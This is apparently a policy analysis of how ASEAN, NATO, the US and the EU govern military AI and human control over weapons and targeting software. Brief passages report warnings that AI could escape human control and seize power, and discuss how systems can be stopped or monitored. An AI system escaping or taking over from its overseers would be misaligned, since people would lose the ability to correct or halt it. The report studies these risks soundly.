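Six months after Penang, defence researchers from nine ASEAN countries met in the Thai resort of Pattaya, from 26 to 29 August 2025, to discuss what the ADMM should do next. They belong to the Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions (NADI), a group of defence institutes and staff colleges. Diplomats call such meetings Track II because participants do not formally speak for their governments. The distinction was slight here, since eight of the twelve speakers held military rank. The nine countries listed in NADI's *Chairman's Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025) did not include Cambodia, which had fought a border conflict with Thailand that July.

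| Country | What its speakers asked for | Would it bind members? |
|---|---|---|
| Brunei | A defence AI code of practice; a joint research and development consortium | No |
| Indonesia | Armed forces' research centre: a permanent working group under the ADMM and a code of responsible military AI. Defence university: a regional code of conduct | Only the code of conduct |
| Laos | A shared framework of ethical guidelines | No |
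| Malaysia | Defence institute: common guidelines first, binding regional policies later. Defence university: ethics, regulations and research guidelines, made within the cyber defence network | Later, and in part unclear |
| Myanmar | A shared framework for responsible use | No |
| Philippines | ASEAN guidelines on responsible use; the civilian guide's principles extended to defence | No |
| Singapore | No new text; better use of existing bodies to monitor risks | No |
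| Thailand | Shared ethical standards and monitoring mechanisms | Unclear |
| Vietnam | A code of AI governance with guidelines, as "a legal foundation" | Unclear |

The Indonesian proposals went furthest. Brigadier General Tarsisius Yoga Pranoto, the armed forces' researcher, wanted a permanent technical body to draft regulations and ethical standards and to bring soldiers, engineers and policymakers together. His proposed code would include limits on use and accountability procedures. First Admiral Ruby Alamsyah, from the defence university, asked for a binding document with "operational limits" and legal requirements for deployment. Either proposal would have begun to resolve the questions that the Penang statement leaves open.

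Brunei's consortium would pool its members' money, experts and equipment for joint projects such as monitoring the sea and responding to disasters, so that they depend less on foreign suppliers. That could matter for human control, because a buyer who can't change the software can't change what it shows the operator. But a consortium that builds sea surveillance tools has no reason to work on how people review targets unless it is paid to.

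The proposal that addressed loss of control most directly came from Adam Leong Kok Wey, a professor at Malaysia's National Defence University, who warned that AI may one day escape human control and begin seizing power itself. He wanted the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, which links the members' military cyber units, to set regional ethics, regulations and research guidelines that would ensure "continued human mastery over AI". He preferred using this network to creating a new body because it would avoid duplication. A serious drawback is that the proposal would also have the network coordinate joint defensive measures and offensive operations, so the people writing the limits would be the ones who wanted to use the systems. The network also has no authority over the companies, mostly outside the region, that train the most capable models, and research guidelines for ASEAN's own laboratories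 would not apply to them.

Seven of the twelve presentations named unequal capacity as an obstacle, because some members are well ahead in AI while others lack the infrastructure and resources to keep up. Alamsyah pointed to the conflict between military secrecy and the need to share data, and to members' differing perceptions of risk. Secrecy is a particular problem for any working group meant to check compliance, because armies want to hide error rates and confidence thresholds from their neighbours. Brigadier General Win Bo, who spoke for Myanmar's armed forces, which took power in a coup in 2021, said that consensus and non-interference preserve trust but can slow the adoption of robust strategies on AI.

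In their joint recommendations, the institutes agreed that the ADMM "should develop" both a code of responsible military AI and a defence AI code of practice, in line with humanitarian law and the civilian guide. They also asked for a long-term roadmap and suggested that ministers "could look into" a centre for sharing information on AI threats. They dropped the permanent working group, the research consortium and the word "binding". They did not explain how the two codes would differ. Indonesia had proposed one and Brunei the other, and the institutes apparently kept both titles because that was the easiest way to agree.

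Even the wish for a code is weaker in RSIS's short summary of the meeting, *NADI Meeting on “Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence”* (2025), where the ministers are only to "consider developing" one. Brunei's speaker, by contrast, made the Penang statement sound stronger than it is by crediting it with stressing transparency and human-in-the-loop oversight, although neither term appears in it. Generous readings like this sometimes become expectations, but a ministry that dislikes the expectation can point to the actual wording.

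### Three members compared

Differences between members help explain why the joint texts are so general. Singapore has the most developed policy. Its defence ministry published principles in 2021 under which military AI should be responsible, safe, reliable and robust. Singapore co-hosted the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, one of a series of intergovernmental meetings that produce voluntary commitments, and helped launch the ADMM's cybersecurity centre in 2023. "Autonomous does not mean unaccountable," Zaqy Mohamad said in Seoul. Singapore is also adopting the technology quickly. Its armed forces announced in August 2025 that new soldiers would learn to operate drones, according to Muhammad Faizal (2025) in *AI in Defence*.

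The Philippines has taken a harder line on law, at least at the UN, where it was among the countries that proposed a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that would ban autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Its defence institutes asked for less in Pattaya. One of the two Philippine speakers wanted ASEAN guidelines. The other wanted ASEAN to extend its civilian guide to defence and align it with NATO standards and the EU's AI Act (which exempts military systems). Both stressed how much AI could help the country monitor its waters, some of which China claims. Diplomats and officers from the same government may want different things, or the officers may have asked ASEAN for what they thought it could deliver.

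Vietnam's position is harder to establish. Senior Colonel Vu Cao Dinh of its defence strategy institute listed five military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons and direct involvement in command and control. He wanted a regional code but suggested that the ADMM concentrate its research and development on "less sensitive fields". His presentation was not official policy. Still, the combination is common in the region: shared rules in general terms, shared projects in disaster relief, and no discussion of the weapons themselves.

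Singapore already has principles and gains little from another set, while the Philippines would probably accept binding rules. If other members want to keep their sensitive systems out of the discussion, a text that all eleven can sign will closely resemble the Penang statement.

### Kuala Lumpur and Cebu

The institutes sent their report to the ministers through ASEAN's senior defence officials. The ministers met in Kuala Lumpur two months later, and Malaysian press coverage suggested that they had adopted something new on AI. But The Star's article, *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement*, quotes Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, speaking before the meeting opened. He said that ministers would adopt a joint statement on AI cooperation, with almost the same title as the February statement.

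The ministers did not adopt a second statement. The Kuala Lumpur Joint Declaration of 31 October 2025 (ADMM, 2025) only "welcomes" the one they had adopted in Penang in February. Singapore's account of the day, MINDEF's *ASEAN Defence Ministers Reaffirm Commitment to Regional Peace* (2025), leads with that declaration and a joint statement on ASEAN's political and security plans. Khaled was probably counting the February statement among the results of Malaysia's year as chair, since he also called 25 initiatives a record for a single year.

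The declaration, issued eight months after Penang, refers to the AI statement only once. The ministers described the statement as promoting collaboration "to enhance collective defence capabilities in AI" and showing the ADMM's active role on security challenges. Their description included capability but left out human judgement and the promise that responsibility will never pass to machines.

The same declaration shows that ministers can adopt detailed documents when they want to. They approved nine that day, none of which dealt with AI. These included rules of procedure for defence colleges, a standard operating procedure for armed forces in a pandemic, and guidelines and a roadmap for the cyber defence network. Leong wanted to put this network in charge of AI rules, so it may yet become useful for that, but the ministers described its roadmap as a means of building up cyber defence.

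The Kuala Lumpur meeting is weak evidence about the Pattaya proposals, because two months is a short time for eleven ministries to agree on a code. The meeting in Cebu, in the Philippines, on 28 and 29 October 2026 is a better test, because ministers had had fourteen months by then. The Philippines had also named AI among the key areas for its year as chair, along with maritime security, disaster resilience and peacekeeping, according to Bernama's *Philippines to Push For Practical Defence Cooperation For ASEAN*.

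AI had dropped out of sight by the time the meeting opened. The Philippine defence secretary, Gilberto Teodoro, asked his colleagues to concentrate on ASEAN's unity, practical cooperation, and food and energy security, according to SunStar's *Asean defense ministers in Cebu for security talks* (2026). The ministers approved five initiatives, which Báo Mới's *Hội nghị ADMM-20* (2026) lists one by one:

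- an exchange programme for young defence leaders
- closer links between the ADMM-Plus and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a broader security dialogue
- a conference on maritime security and emerging technologies
- a seminar on chemical, biological and radiological threats
- a guide to the ADMM's own practices and protocols

The maritime conference, which the Philippines will co-host with India in 2027, comes closest to the subject. Officers could discuss AI there if the hosts put it on the programme.

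Ministers also adopted a statement marking the fiftieth anniversary of the region's 1976 friendship treaty, and the Manila Joint Declaration, titled *Navigating Our Future Together*, marking the ADMM's twentieth anniversary. Daily Tribune's *ASEAN defense talks yield new initiatives, security agreements* quotes Teodoro as saying that the two texts "outline a desired way forward" and reaffirm shared principles. The press accounts mention no passage on AI in the Manila declaration. It may well welcome the Penang statement again, as the Kuala Lumpur declaration did, but it probably does not contain a code of responsible military AI, because the press would have reported one.

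Teodoro's opening remarks contain a partial defence of this record. He said that national policy and diplomacy limit what governments can state in public, and that defence officials should be able to speak candidly to one another in private. Ministers may therefore have discussed AI more seriously than their documents suggest. Private talks can prevent a misunderstanding between two navies, but they don't produce rules that a company, a court or a junior officer can cite.

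### The wider forum

The commitment to involve expert groups brings in the ADMM-Plus, which includes ASEAN's eleven members and their eight partners. Several of these partners make and export military AI that ASEAN's armies might buy. An understanding on human control among all nineteen countries would therefore include suppliers as well as buyers, which a text agreed by ASEAN alone cannot do.

Seven expert groups do the practical work, on subjects such as maritime security, peacekeeping and cyber security. Canada, France, Germany, Türkiye and the United Kingdom are observing them in the 2024–2027 cycle. The groups run exercises, which Muhammad Faizal suggests using to develop rules. In a maritime exercise, officers could use AI to predict what a vessel intends to do and send sea drones to cover large areas, then work out what they needed to know and when. He says this could lead to advance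 notice of drone deployments near maritime borders, joint tests of how useful drones are in coordinated patrols, and a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight.

This is probably the most promising idea for human control now circulating around the ADMM. Officers from rival navies are more likely to agree that an operator needs, say, two minutes to check a contact if they have all just failed to do it in thirty seconds. The idea also suits a forum that avoids legal commitments. Its weakness is that exercises at sea would not show much about how an army draws up target lists in a city.

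The eight partners can also block a joint statement by the wider forum, which needs everyone's agreement, though they have no vote on the ADMM's own texts. In November 2015 the forum's ministers met in Kuala Lumpur but did not issue a planned joint declaration because China and the United States could not agree on whether to mention the South China Sea. Military AI would cause a dispute of its own, since both Russia and the United States have resisted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons at the UN.

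So far the forum has avoided that dispute by not addressing the subject. In its joint statement of 1 November 2025, ADMM-Plus (2025) marked fifteen years of cooperation without mentioning AI, and described members' contributions to the expert groups as "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding". In Cebu a year later the wider forum adopted a joint statement on youth, peace and security. *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* (Angeles, 2026) reported that Teodoro also urged the partners to uphold international law. Chinese experts complained that the gathering had turned into geopolitical bloc-building, according to *ADMM‑Plus convenes with China topics being exploited* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. A forum this divided can probably still run an exercise, but it is unlikely to agree on what counts as control of a weapon.

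### Singapore's turn in 2027

Singapore took over the chair of both meetings from the Philippines on 29 October 2026. On paper it is the member best placed to revive the subject, because it has its own principles, the cybersecurity centre and years of involvement in the international summits. Members of its government also speak unusually directly about loss of control. The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who has built AI agents himself, told an investment conference on 7 October 2026 that nobody who claims absolute control over an autonomous agent can be believed, according to CNA's *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair*. He also argued that new international agreements would act as "good brakes" that let countries move fast, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore to deepen integration, widen external ties as Asean chair in 2027* (2026).

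Singapore's announced plans for AI in ASEAN are civilian, however. The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* reported in June 2026 that Singapore would help more small firms, workers and governments to use AI, and invest in shared language models and governance toolkits. ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration on AI for small businesses at their Manila summit on 15 November 2026, which makes it more recent than ASEAN's text on oversight of military AI. Asianet Newsable's *ASEAN Leaders Back New AI Declaration to Boost MSME Digital Growth* reported that the declaration encouraged members to strengthen voluntary frameworks that include human oversight.

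AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) reports that the incoming ADMM chair, Chan Chun Sing, spoke in Cebu about building "an overlapping network of bilateral and plurilateral ties". His ministry's main project for 2027 is a defence cooperation framework between ASEAN and the United States, which Washington proposed but has not yet described in detail. Analysts expect it to cover maritime security, training and capacity-building, according to Head Topics' *Singapore to develop US-ASEAN defence framework as ADMM chair in 2027*. The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also wants the two sides' forces to operate together more easily. If that comes to include American surveillance software or drones, Southeast Asian armies may adopt the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" along with the equipment, before ASEAN has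 agreed on its own.

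## NATO: six principles, a review board and a dominant member

NATO's allies already share a phrase much like the American one. In October 2021 their defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy, which includes six Principles of Responsible Use. The full strategy is not public, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted, but NATO released a summary containing the complete principles. In the summary, NATO and its allies commit to ensuring that the AI applications they develop or consider for deployment follow all six.

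### What the six principles require

| Principle | What it requires | Closest US principle of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use follow national and international law, including humanitarian and human rights law "as applicable" | None |
| Responsibility and accountability | People use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human is clearly responsible | Responsible |
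| Explainability and traceability | Applications are "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks at NATO or national level | Traceable |
| Reliability | Each application has well-defined uses, and tests cover those uses throughout its life | Reliable |
| Governability | People can interact with the system suitably, detect unintended consequences and act on them, for example by switching it off | Governable |
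| Bias mitigation | Developers and users take steps to minimise unintended bias in applications and data | Equitable |

The last column refers to the five ethical principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020. *The DoD's Approach to Responsible AI & The Responsible AI Toolkit* (Brooks, 2024) lists them with their definitions. NATO added lawfulness and otherwise stayed close to the American wording, but one of its changes matters for human control. The US principle on traceability requires "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology. NATO requires the application to be understandable, and an application can be understandable to its designers even if the officer on shift does not understand it.

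Like ASEAN's statement, the responsibility principle assigns responsibility without guaranteeing control. "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" could in theory fill that gap, but NATO did not define "appropriate" or name anyone to decide what it means. A commander who sends an untested system over a city would surely fall short of that standard, but an officer who approves a target every 20 seconds might meet it if the ministry considers that pace appropriate in a major war. The principle does improve on the ASEAN text by covering the development of AI as well as its use, so it also applies to whoever sets the confidence threshold months before an attack.

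Governability is the only one of NATO's principles about stopping a system, and it is loosely worded. It applies when a system shows "unintended behaviour". A Harpy drone that attacked a civilian airport's radar would be doing what its designers intended, so it isn't clear that the principle requires anyone to be able to call it off. Human control also means being able to stop a system that works as designed but is attacking the wrong target. The American version requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a deployed system, whereas NATO mentions those two steps only as examples. NATO also does not specify who must be able to take them, so an automatic monitor might be enough.

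Measured against the five questions for any text, the principles do well on coverage. They apply to all types of AI applications, including target-list software and language models as well as weapons. They also cover decisions throughout a system's life, so a force should retest a system after installing a major update or moving software trained on desert footage to a city. But the principles do not specify how many targets a headquarters may approve in a day or how much civilian harm NATO will accept. They also give reviewers no minimum time per case and no right to refuse.

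NATO is as weak as ASEAN on verification and breaches. Verification takes place "at either a NATO and/or national level", so each defence ministry may check itself. NATO states no consequence for a breach. It calls the principles a "baseline" for allies, some of which already had principles of their own.

### From a principle to a test

Before engineers can build governability into a system, someone has to turn it into a requirement such as "the operator can halt the system from any screen within two seconds". Someone else then has to test whether the system meets that requirement.

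NATO gave the first part of this job to its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, whose mandate it published in October 2022. Each ally nominates one member, who may be an official, an engineer, a lawyer or an academic. The board mostly writes tools, and under its mandate the people who run AI projects inside NATO's own commands and agencies periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Those commands and agencies must also meet a certification standard "once issued". National armed forces, which own nearly all of the alliance's weapons, may choose to use the board's tools. The board cannot inspect an ally's army or halt a project, and its products must not create "unnecessary barriers" to rapid adoption.

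The certification standard was the board's main project. Work on it began in February 2023, and NATO (2023) expected to finish by the end of that year. It promised "concrete checks and balances", especially on governability, traceability and reliability. The board planned a process standard, which certifies how an organisation develops and tests its systems. Such a certificate could show that a company has a procedure for testing the stop button, but not that a tired officer can find the button at night.

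NATO does not appear to have published the standard by December 2026, almost three years after the deadline, and several documents suggest that it was still unfinished after 2023. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), written by a NATO adviser in May 2024, lists the alliance's milestones on new technologies since 2021 but does not include the standard. Two of the main challenges it names are that AI is "still a black box" and that technology is outpacing rules and standards. In July 2024 NATO wrote that it needed to strengthen its understanding of certification and develop a recommendation on best practices. In June 2026 the NATO Innovation Fund, a venture capital fund that works with the alliance on responsible use, wrote that NATO "is building relevant frameworks" and mentioned no finished standard. If a version exists for internal use, companies and parliaments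 can't see what it requires.

A toolkit exists, but it is not public either. In autumn 2024 Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, said that his team had worked with NATO to develop a NATO version of its toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon developing ‘Responsible AI’ guides for defense, intelligence, interagency*. The team matched the American contents to NATO's principles.

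The American original, an interactive checklist, gives some idea of what NATO staff use. As Brooks describes it, a project team works through six groups of activities, records its worries as "statements of concern" and tracks them throughout the system's life. The toolkit links the team to more than 70 tools, such as software that detects bias in data. It also marks "gates" between phases of development, but these are recommendations, so a team can pass through one with unresolved concerns without breaking a rule. The checklist helps a conscientious team remember things, but it is much less effective with a team under pressure to deliver, because the team fills it in itself.

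### The 2024 revision and NATO's stronger instruments

The allies revised the strategy in July 2024, mainly to speed up adoption. They kept the six principles and said they wanted more standards, assessment templates and review processes, along with a shared testing network built on the test centres of DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. The public summary doesn't mention the review board. The allies listed accountability in teams of humans and machines as one of the issues that merited NATO's attention, although the responsibility principle of 2021 should already have settled it.

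In the revision, the allies also decided to use NATO's defence planning process for "measurable steps to integrate AI" into their capabilities. The process is one of the alliance's few effective ways to influence national forces. NATO sets each ally targets for the forces and equipment it should provide, then reviews its progress. An ally cannot veto its own targets alone, which is unusual in an organisation that runs on consensus. A ministry may therefore have to explain to its allies why it has too little AI, but it will not have to explain why its officers accept almost all of the software's recommendations unless the allies add a target on human control.

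Standardization agreements could serve a similar purpose, since they commit the allies that ratify them. NATO uses them for doctrine as well as equipment, and it has its own doctrine on targeting. The allies could add a duty to log every approval and refusal, or to test reviewers with planted errors. No published NATO text on AI commits them to either. On paper, NATO has all the steps needed to get from a principle to a fielded system, but so far the allies have used the strongest of them to spread AI and left human control to self-assessment.

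### Maven: a purchase by NATO itself

NATO's own purchases are the fairest test of this arrangement, because the board's rules are voluntary for allies but binding on NATO's commands. In March 2025 a NATO agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American data-analysis company. Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for all of the alliance's military operations, was to use it for tasks including planning, targeting and combining intelligence. When NATO announced the deal that April, it emphasised that the purchase had taken only six months from defining the requirement.

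Two NATO commitments applied to the Maven purchase. In its 2021 strategy NATO undertook to carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before deploying AI, and the board's mandate required the project's owner to assess compliance with the principles. NATO has not released either assessment, a summary, or the name of the office responsible. The assessments may still have been done. The toolkit was available to NATO staff by then, and much of the content would be secret in any case. But the date of an assessment and the rank of the person who signed it would not help an enemy, and without them nobody outside NATO can tell whether the principles had any effect on the purchase.

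The principles are also hard to apply to Maven. Reliability depends on well-defined uses, but a headquarters can add new data, models and tasks to the platform. Testing it once before purchase would provide little evidence about a function added a year later.

Maven poses a different problem for governability. Staff can easily switch it off, since it is software on a screen, but it lets a headquarters work with far fewer people. A headquarters that has cut its staff accordingly cannot manage without Maven in the middle of a war, so its commanders would have a strong reason never to deactivate it. A serious test of governability would have a headquarters run an exercise with the software turned off and see whether its staff could still check a target.

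### The Innovation Fund's investment rules

The NATO Innovation Fund is a smaller but better documented case. It buys stakes in start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses. Twenty-four allies finance it, but the United States does not.

Under the NATO Innovation Fund's *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026), staff assess a company, its business plan and its technology against NATO's principles before investing. They also consider wider risks and the attitude of the company's managers. After investing, they review responsible use every year and agree on an action plan with the company. The fund also follows the UN's eleven guiding principles of 2019, including the requirement about weapons decisions that ASEAN's ministers left out. This is further than NATO itself has gone in public, and the fund's sanction is to refuse to invest.

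The sanction is much weaker once the fund has invested. The fund does not state what happens if a company fails a yearly review, and it has published its method but no results for individual companies. Its list of forbidden investments includes alcohol and weapons that international law prohibits, such as cluster bombs and anti-personnel mines, but not autonomous weapons that nobody can call back. The fund could own part of a company that makes an autonomous weapon of this kind if its staff judged the design to be consistent with the six principles. The principles are so loose that this judgement would depend heavily on who made it.

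### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has the alliance's most detailed rules on human control. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023 (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). Its central requirement is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's account of the revision, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), uses the same phrase.

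The directive turns this vague standard into a procedure. Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development starts and again before troops receive them. The main exceptions are weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming fire. Developers must test that a weapon works as commanders expect, including against an enemy who tries to deceive it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to the defence secretary about the directive, says its procedures also ensure that these weapons operate within a limited area and that people can stop them.

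The US directive requires far more than NATO's principles do, including named officials, two approval points and engineering tests, but it has large gaps. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the United States with being the first country to publish such a detailed policy, but criticised the 2023 version for keeping waivers of the senior reviews and leaving key terms ambiguous. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's policy director for emerging capabilities, said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. Allies therefore cannot see how often a weapon fails the procedure.

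The directive is an internal order that the department can rewrite without asking Congress or any ally, so one government decides how long the strictest procedure for human control in NATO lasts.

### What Washington changed in 2025 and 2026

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its buyers to use contract terms that permit "any lawful use" of the AI they acquire, which led to disputes with AI companies.

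In April 2026, the US military revised its doctrine on choosing targets. The document is not public, but Bloomberg's reporters reviewed it, and NDTV republished their report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as a human in the loop, with a person initiating each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. These passages are in a chapter on the future and do not authorise any weapon. The doctrine says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions".

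On 5 June 2026 the president ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon must now also review the directive every year, its first fixed revision cycle according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up AI adoption, but part of it resembles NATO's principles. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That is arguably better than NATO's governability principle, because it does not depend on the system first behaving in unintended ways.

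The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which American forces depend. European allies have the same worry about American suppliers, and a NATO command that runs on Palantir's software has good reason to ask for a similar clause. NATO has not disclosed whether its Maven contract contains one.

Gallego warned that a rushed update could weaken testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths in allied countries. He asked whether the department briefed allies when it fielded autonomous weapons in their territory or moved them through it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* instead treated the revision as a chance to tighten the text's definitions, since people use terms like "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably. The deadline passed on 3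 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. The update may be late, or the department may not have released it.

Meanwhile, The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer on 30 September. The command is still a plan, with a path to its creation due by 1 October 2027, and some of the powers Hegseth described may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. It may arrive sooner than its critics expect, since Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December that the project's leaders had already set deadlines for the next steps.

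Some of the evidence points the other way. Rules that took effect in September 2026 require a person to review and approve AI-written changes to safety-critical code, and require developers to record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The 2020 principles have also survived. In February 2026 the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, still described its toolkit as a way to address "potential risks and ethical considerations". By August the CDAO had cut "and ethical considerations", but it continued to cite the ethical principles. One deleted phrase on a web page is weak evidence, although it fits the general direction.

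### Whether the principles bind the strongest ally

An optimist would expect the principles to hold because the allies have to fight together. Armies that want to connect their systems need to trust each other's software. Johnson hoped that an ally's certificate could one day replace an American test, which would save both sides a great deal of time. That gives even the Pentagon a reason to keep its checks compatible with NATO's. NATO also decides by consensus, so Washington cannot delete or weaken a principle unless every other ally agrees. The 2024 revision left all six principles unchanged, and the Innovation Fund, which has no American money, still applies them.

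On the other reading, NATO's norms follow those of its strongest ally. The United States had its principles more than a year before NATO did, and by 2021 the Pentagon was already using "responsible AI" as its framework for working with allies, according to *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021). NATO then adopted similar wording, an adapted American toolkit and an American targeting system. NATO also drew on the approaches of other allies. But the Pentagon team that adapted the toolkit was also updating the Pentagon's own version to fit a presidential memorandum of October 2024, which the White House rescinded in June 2026. It is not publicly known whether NATO's version has changed since.

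The second reading explains more of what has happened so far. Interoperability keeps standards high only if some ally will refuse to connect to a system that falls short. Refusing an American system would harm most allies far more than it would harm the United States, because they depend on American intelligence and command networks. Mutual acceptance of certificates can also lower standards, because if every ally accepts the American certificate and Washington then relaxes its tests, the weaker standard spreads through the alliance without a vote.

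The United States could move from human approval to human monitoring without breaching any of the principles, so it has no need to ask for a change in their wording. A person would still be responsible, the human–machine interaction could still count as appropriate, and someone could still switch the system off if it malfunctioned. A rule that an officer must see the evidence and have a set time for each target would be much harder to comply with in name only, and any ally could point to the breach.

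The allies' best leverage comes from American forces' dependence on bases, ports and airspace in Europe, not from the principles. Gallego's letter warned that a single accident with an autonomous weapon could lead a host country to restrict or revoke access. A host government could act earlier by asking for test results and a working stop function before it admits a new autonomous system to its territory, and it would not need NATO's consensus. But governments that fear losing American protection will be slow to ask, and they often host the most American troops.

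## The European Union: research money with conditions and engineering guidelines

Most members of the European Union also belong to NATO. Unlike NATO, the Union can pass laws that companies and public authorities must obey. It passed one on AI in 2024, but that law leaves out the armed forces. For military AI, the Union instead has a condition on research money and a set of engineering guidelines that its defence agency published in May 2025.

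### Where the AI Act stops

The AI Act sets its heaviest duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 14 is closer to a usable rule on human control than anything ASEAN or NATO has adopted. Suppliers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it. If the system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may exempt the police and border guards. These duties do not apply yet, and they will not bind armies when they take effect.

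The EU's AI Act does not cover AI sold or used "exclusively for military, defence, or national security purposes", as quoted in the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). The exclusion applies regardless of who does the work, so a private contractor that runs targeting software for a ministry is also outside the Act. Governments kept control of this field because the EU treaties leave national security to each member state.

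The word "exclusively" determines how the Act treats dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so the same program can move in or out of the Act's scope when its use changes.

| Case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company builds target-recognition software only for an army | No |
| A company sells one face-recognition system to the police and to an army | Yes to the product and to police use, no to the army's use |
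| An army adapts a commercial program to find targets | Not to the army's use |
| An army lends its drone-analysis software to the police | Yes, while the police use it |

Armies may benefit from the second case. A supplier that has to build a stop function and a log for its police customers will probably keep them in the version it sells to the army, because maintaining two versions costs money. The army can still ask the supplier to remove them. This benefit doesn't extend to software with no civilian market, such as a program that ranks people as targets. Such software most needs a reviewer who can reject it.

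### A ban attached to grants

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* gave the European Defence Fund just under €8 billion for joint weapons research and development from 2021 to 2027. Article 10 bars support for "lethal autonomous weapons without the possibility for meaningful human control" over the choice of targets and the decision to attack when striking people. Turek, a European Parliament lawyer writing in a personal capacity, calls the regulation the first legally binding EU act to deal explicitly with autonomy in weapons (*The European Defence Fund*, 2024).

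The ban goes further than international law, which does not specifically prohibit autonomous weapons. The preamble, as reproduced by EU Monitor, lists these weapons separately from products that international law prohibits, so lawmakers did not wait for a treaty.

The first difficulty is that the word "possibility" can be read in two ways. If a consortium designed a drone with one setting that waits for an operator's approval and another that attacks by itself, it could argue that meaningful control is possible because the operator can choose the first setting. A strict official would answer that the drone in its second setting is the weapon the ban describes, and that the EU would be paying for it. The regulation does not define meaningful human control, so the European Commission has to decide when it assesses the proposal.

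It is also unclear what counts as a strike against humans. A drone attack on foot soldiers clearly counts. A drone that attacks tanks will kill their crews, but its designers could say that it targets vehicles. If that reading is correct, the ban does not cover most of the weapons that armies want to automate, because sensors can find a tank or a radar far more easily than a lawful human target.

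The exception in the same article gives some support to the wider reading. It lets the Fund pay for early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes. The usual example is a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for the crew. A missile has nobody on board, so if the ban covered only attacks aimed at people, such a gun would not have needed an exception. The exception makes more sense if an attack on a crewed aircraft counts as a strike against humans. Lawmakers sometimes add exceptions just to be safe, so the argument doesn't settle the matter. "Defensive" is also a loose term, since the owner of an automatic gun that fires at anyone approaching a border would call it defensive.

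The ban covers only weapons. The Fund's predecessor paid for AI4DEF, a project on AI for situational awareness, decision-making and planning. AI4DEF does not appear to draw up target lists, but the ban would not stop a later project from doing so, because the result would be a decision-support system, not a weapon.

The Fund's small budget also limits the ban's reach. The Fund spends a little over €1 billion a year, while member states spent more than €340 billion on defence in 2024. But the ban also covers some national spending. The EU pays about a fifth of the cost of most prototypes, plus bonuses in some cases, and governments or companies pay the rest. Because the ban applies to the whole project, a ministry that wants EU funding must accept the ban on the money it contributes too.

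The condition has little effect after the project ends. The companies keep the results, and a ministry can pay them to change the software. If the original drone waited for approval, an update could remove that step without using EU money or breaking the Fund's rules. The regulation sets much tighter limits on transferring results outside the Union than on how a member state's own army uses them.

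### From application to grant

Article 7 sets out the ethics procedure. Companies and institutes apply as a group and submit an ethics self-assessment with their proposal. Before it signs a grant, the Commission screens the proposal with the help of independent experts, some of whom specialise in defence ethics. If they find serious or complex issues, they carry out a fuller assessment. The Commission can then add conditions to the grant agreement, which makes them contractual duties. The partners must also obtain any approvals that national or local ethics committees require. The Commission can check projects while they are running, and it can refuse or end any it finds ethically unacceptable.

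The EU screens projects before it releases any money, when engineers can still add a stop function cheaply. A state's weapons review may come years later, when the ministry has a finished product and a budget to defend. The EU can also enforce its conditions by withholding payment, which neither ASEAN's ministers nor NATO's review board can do to a national project.

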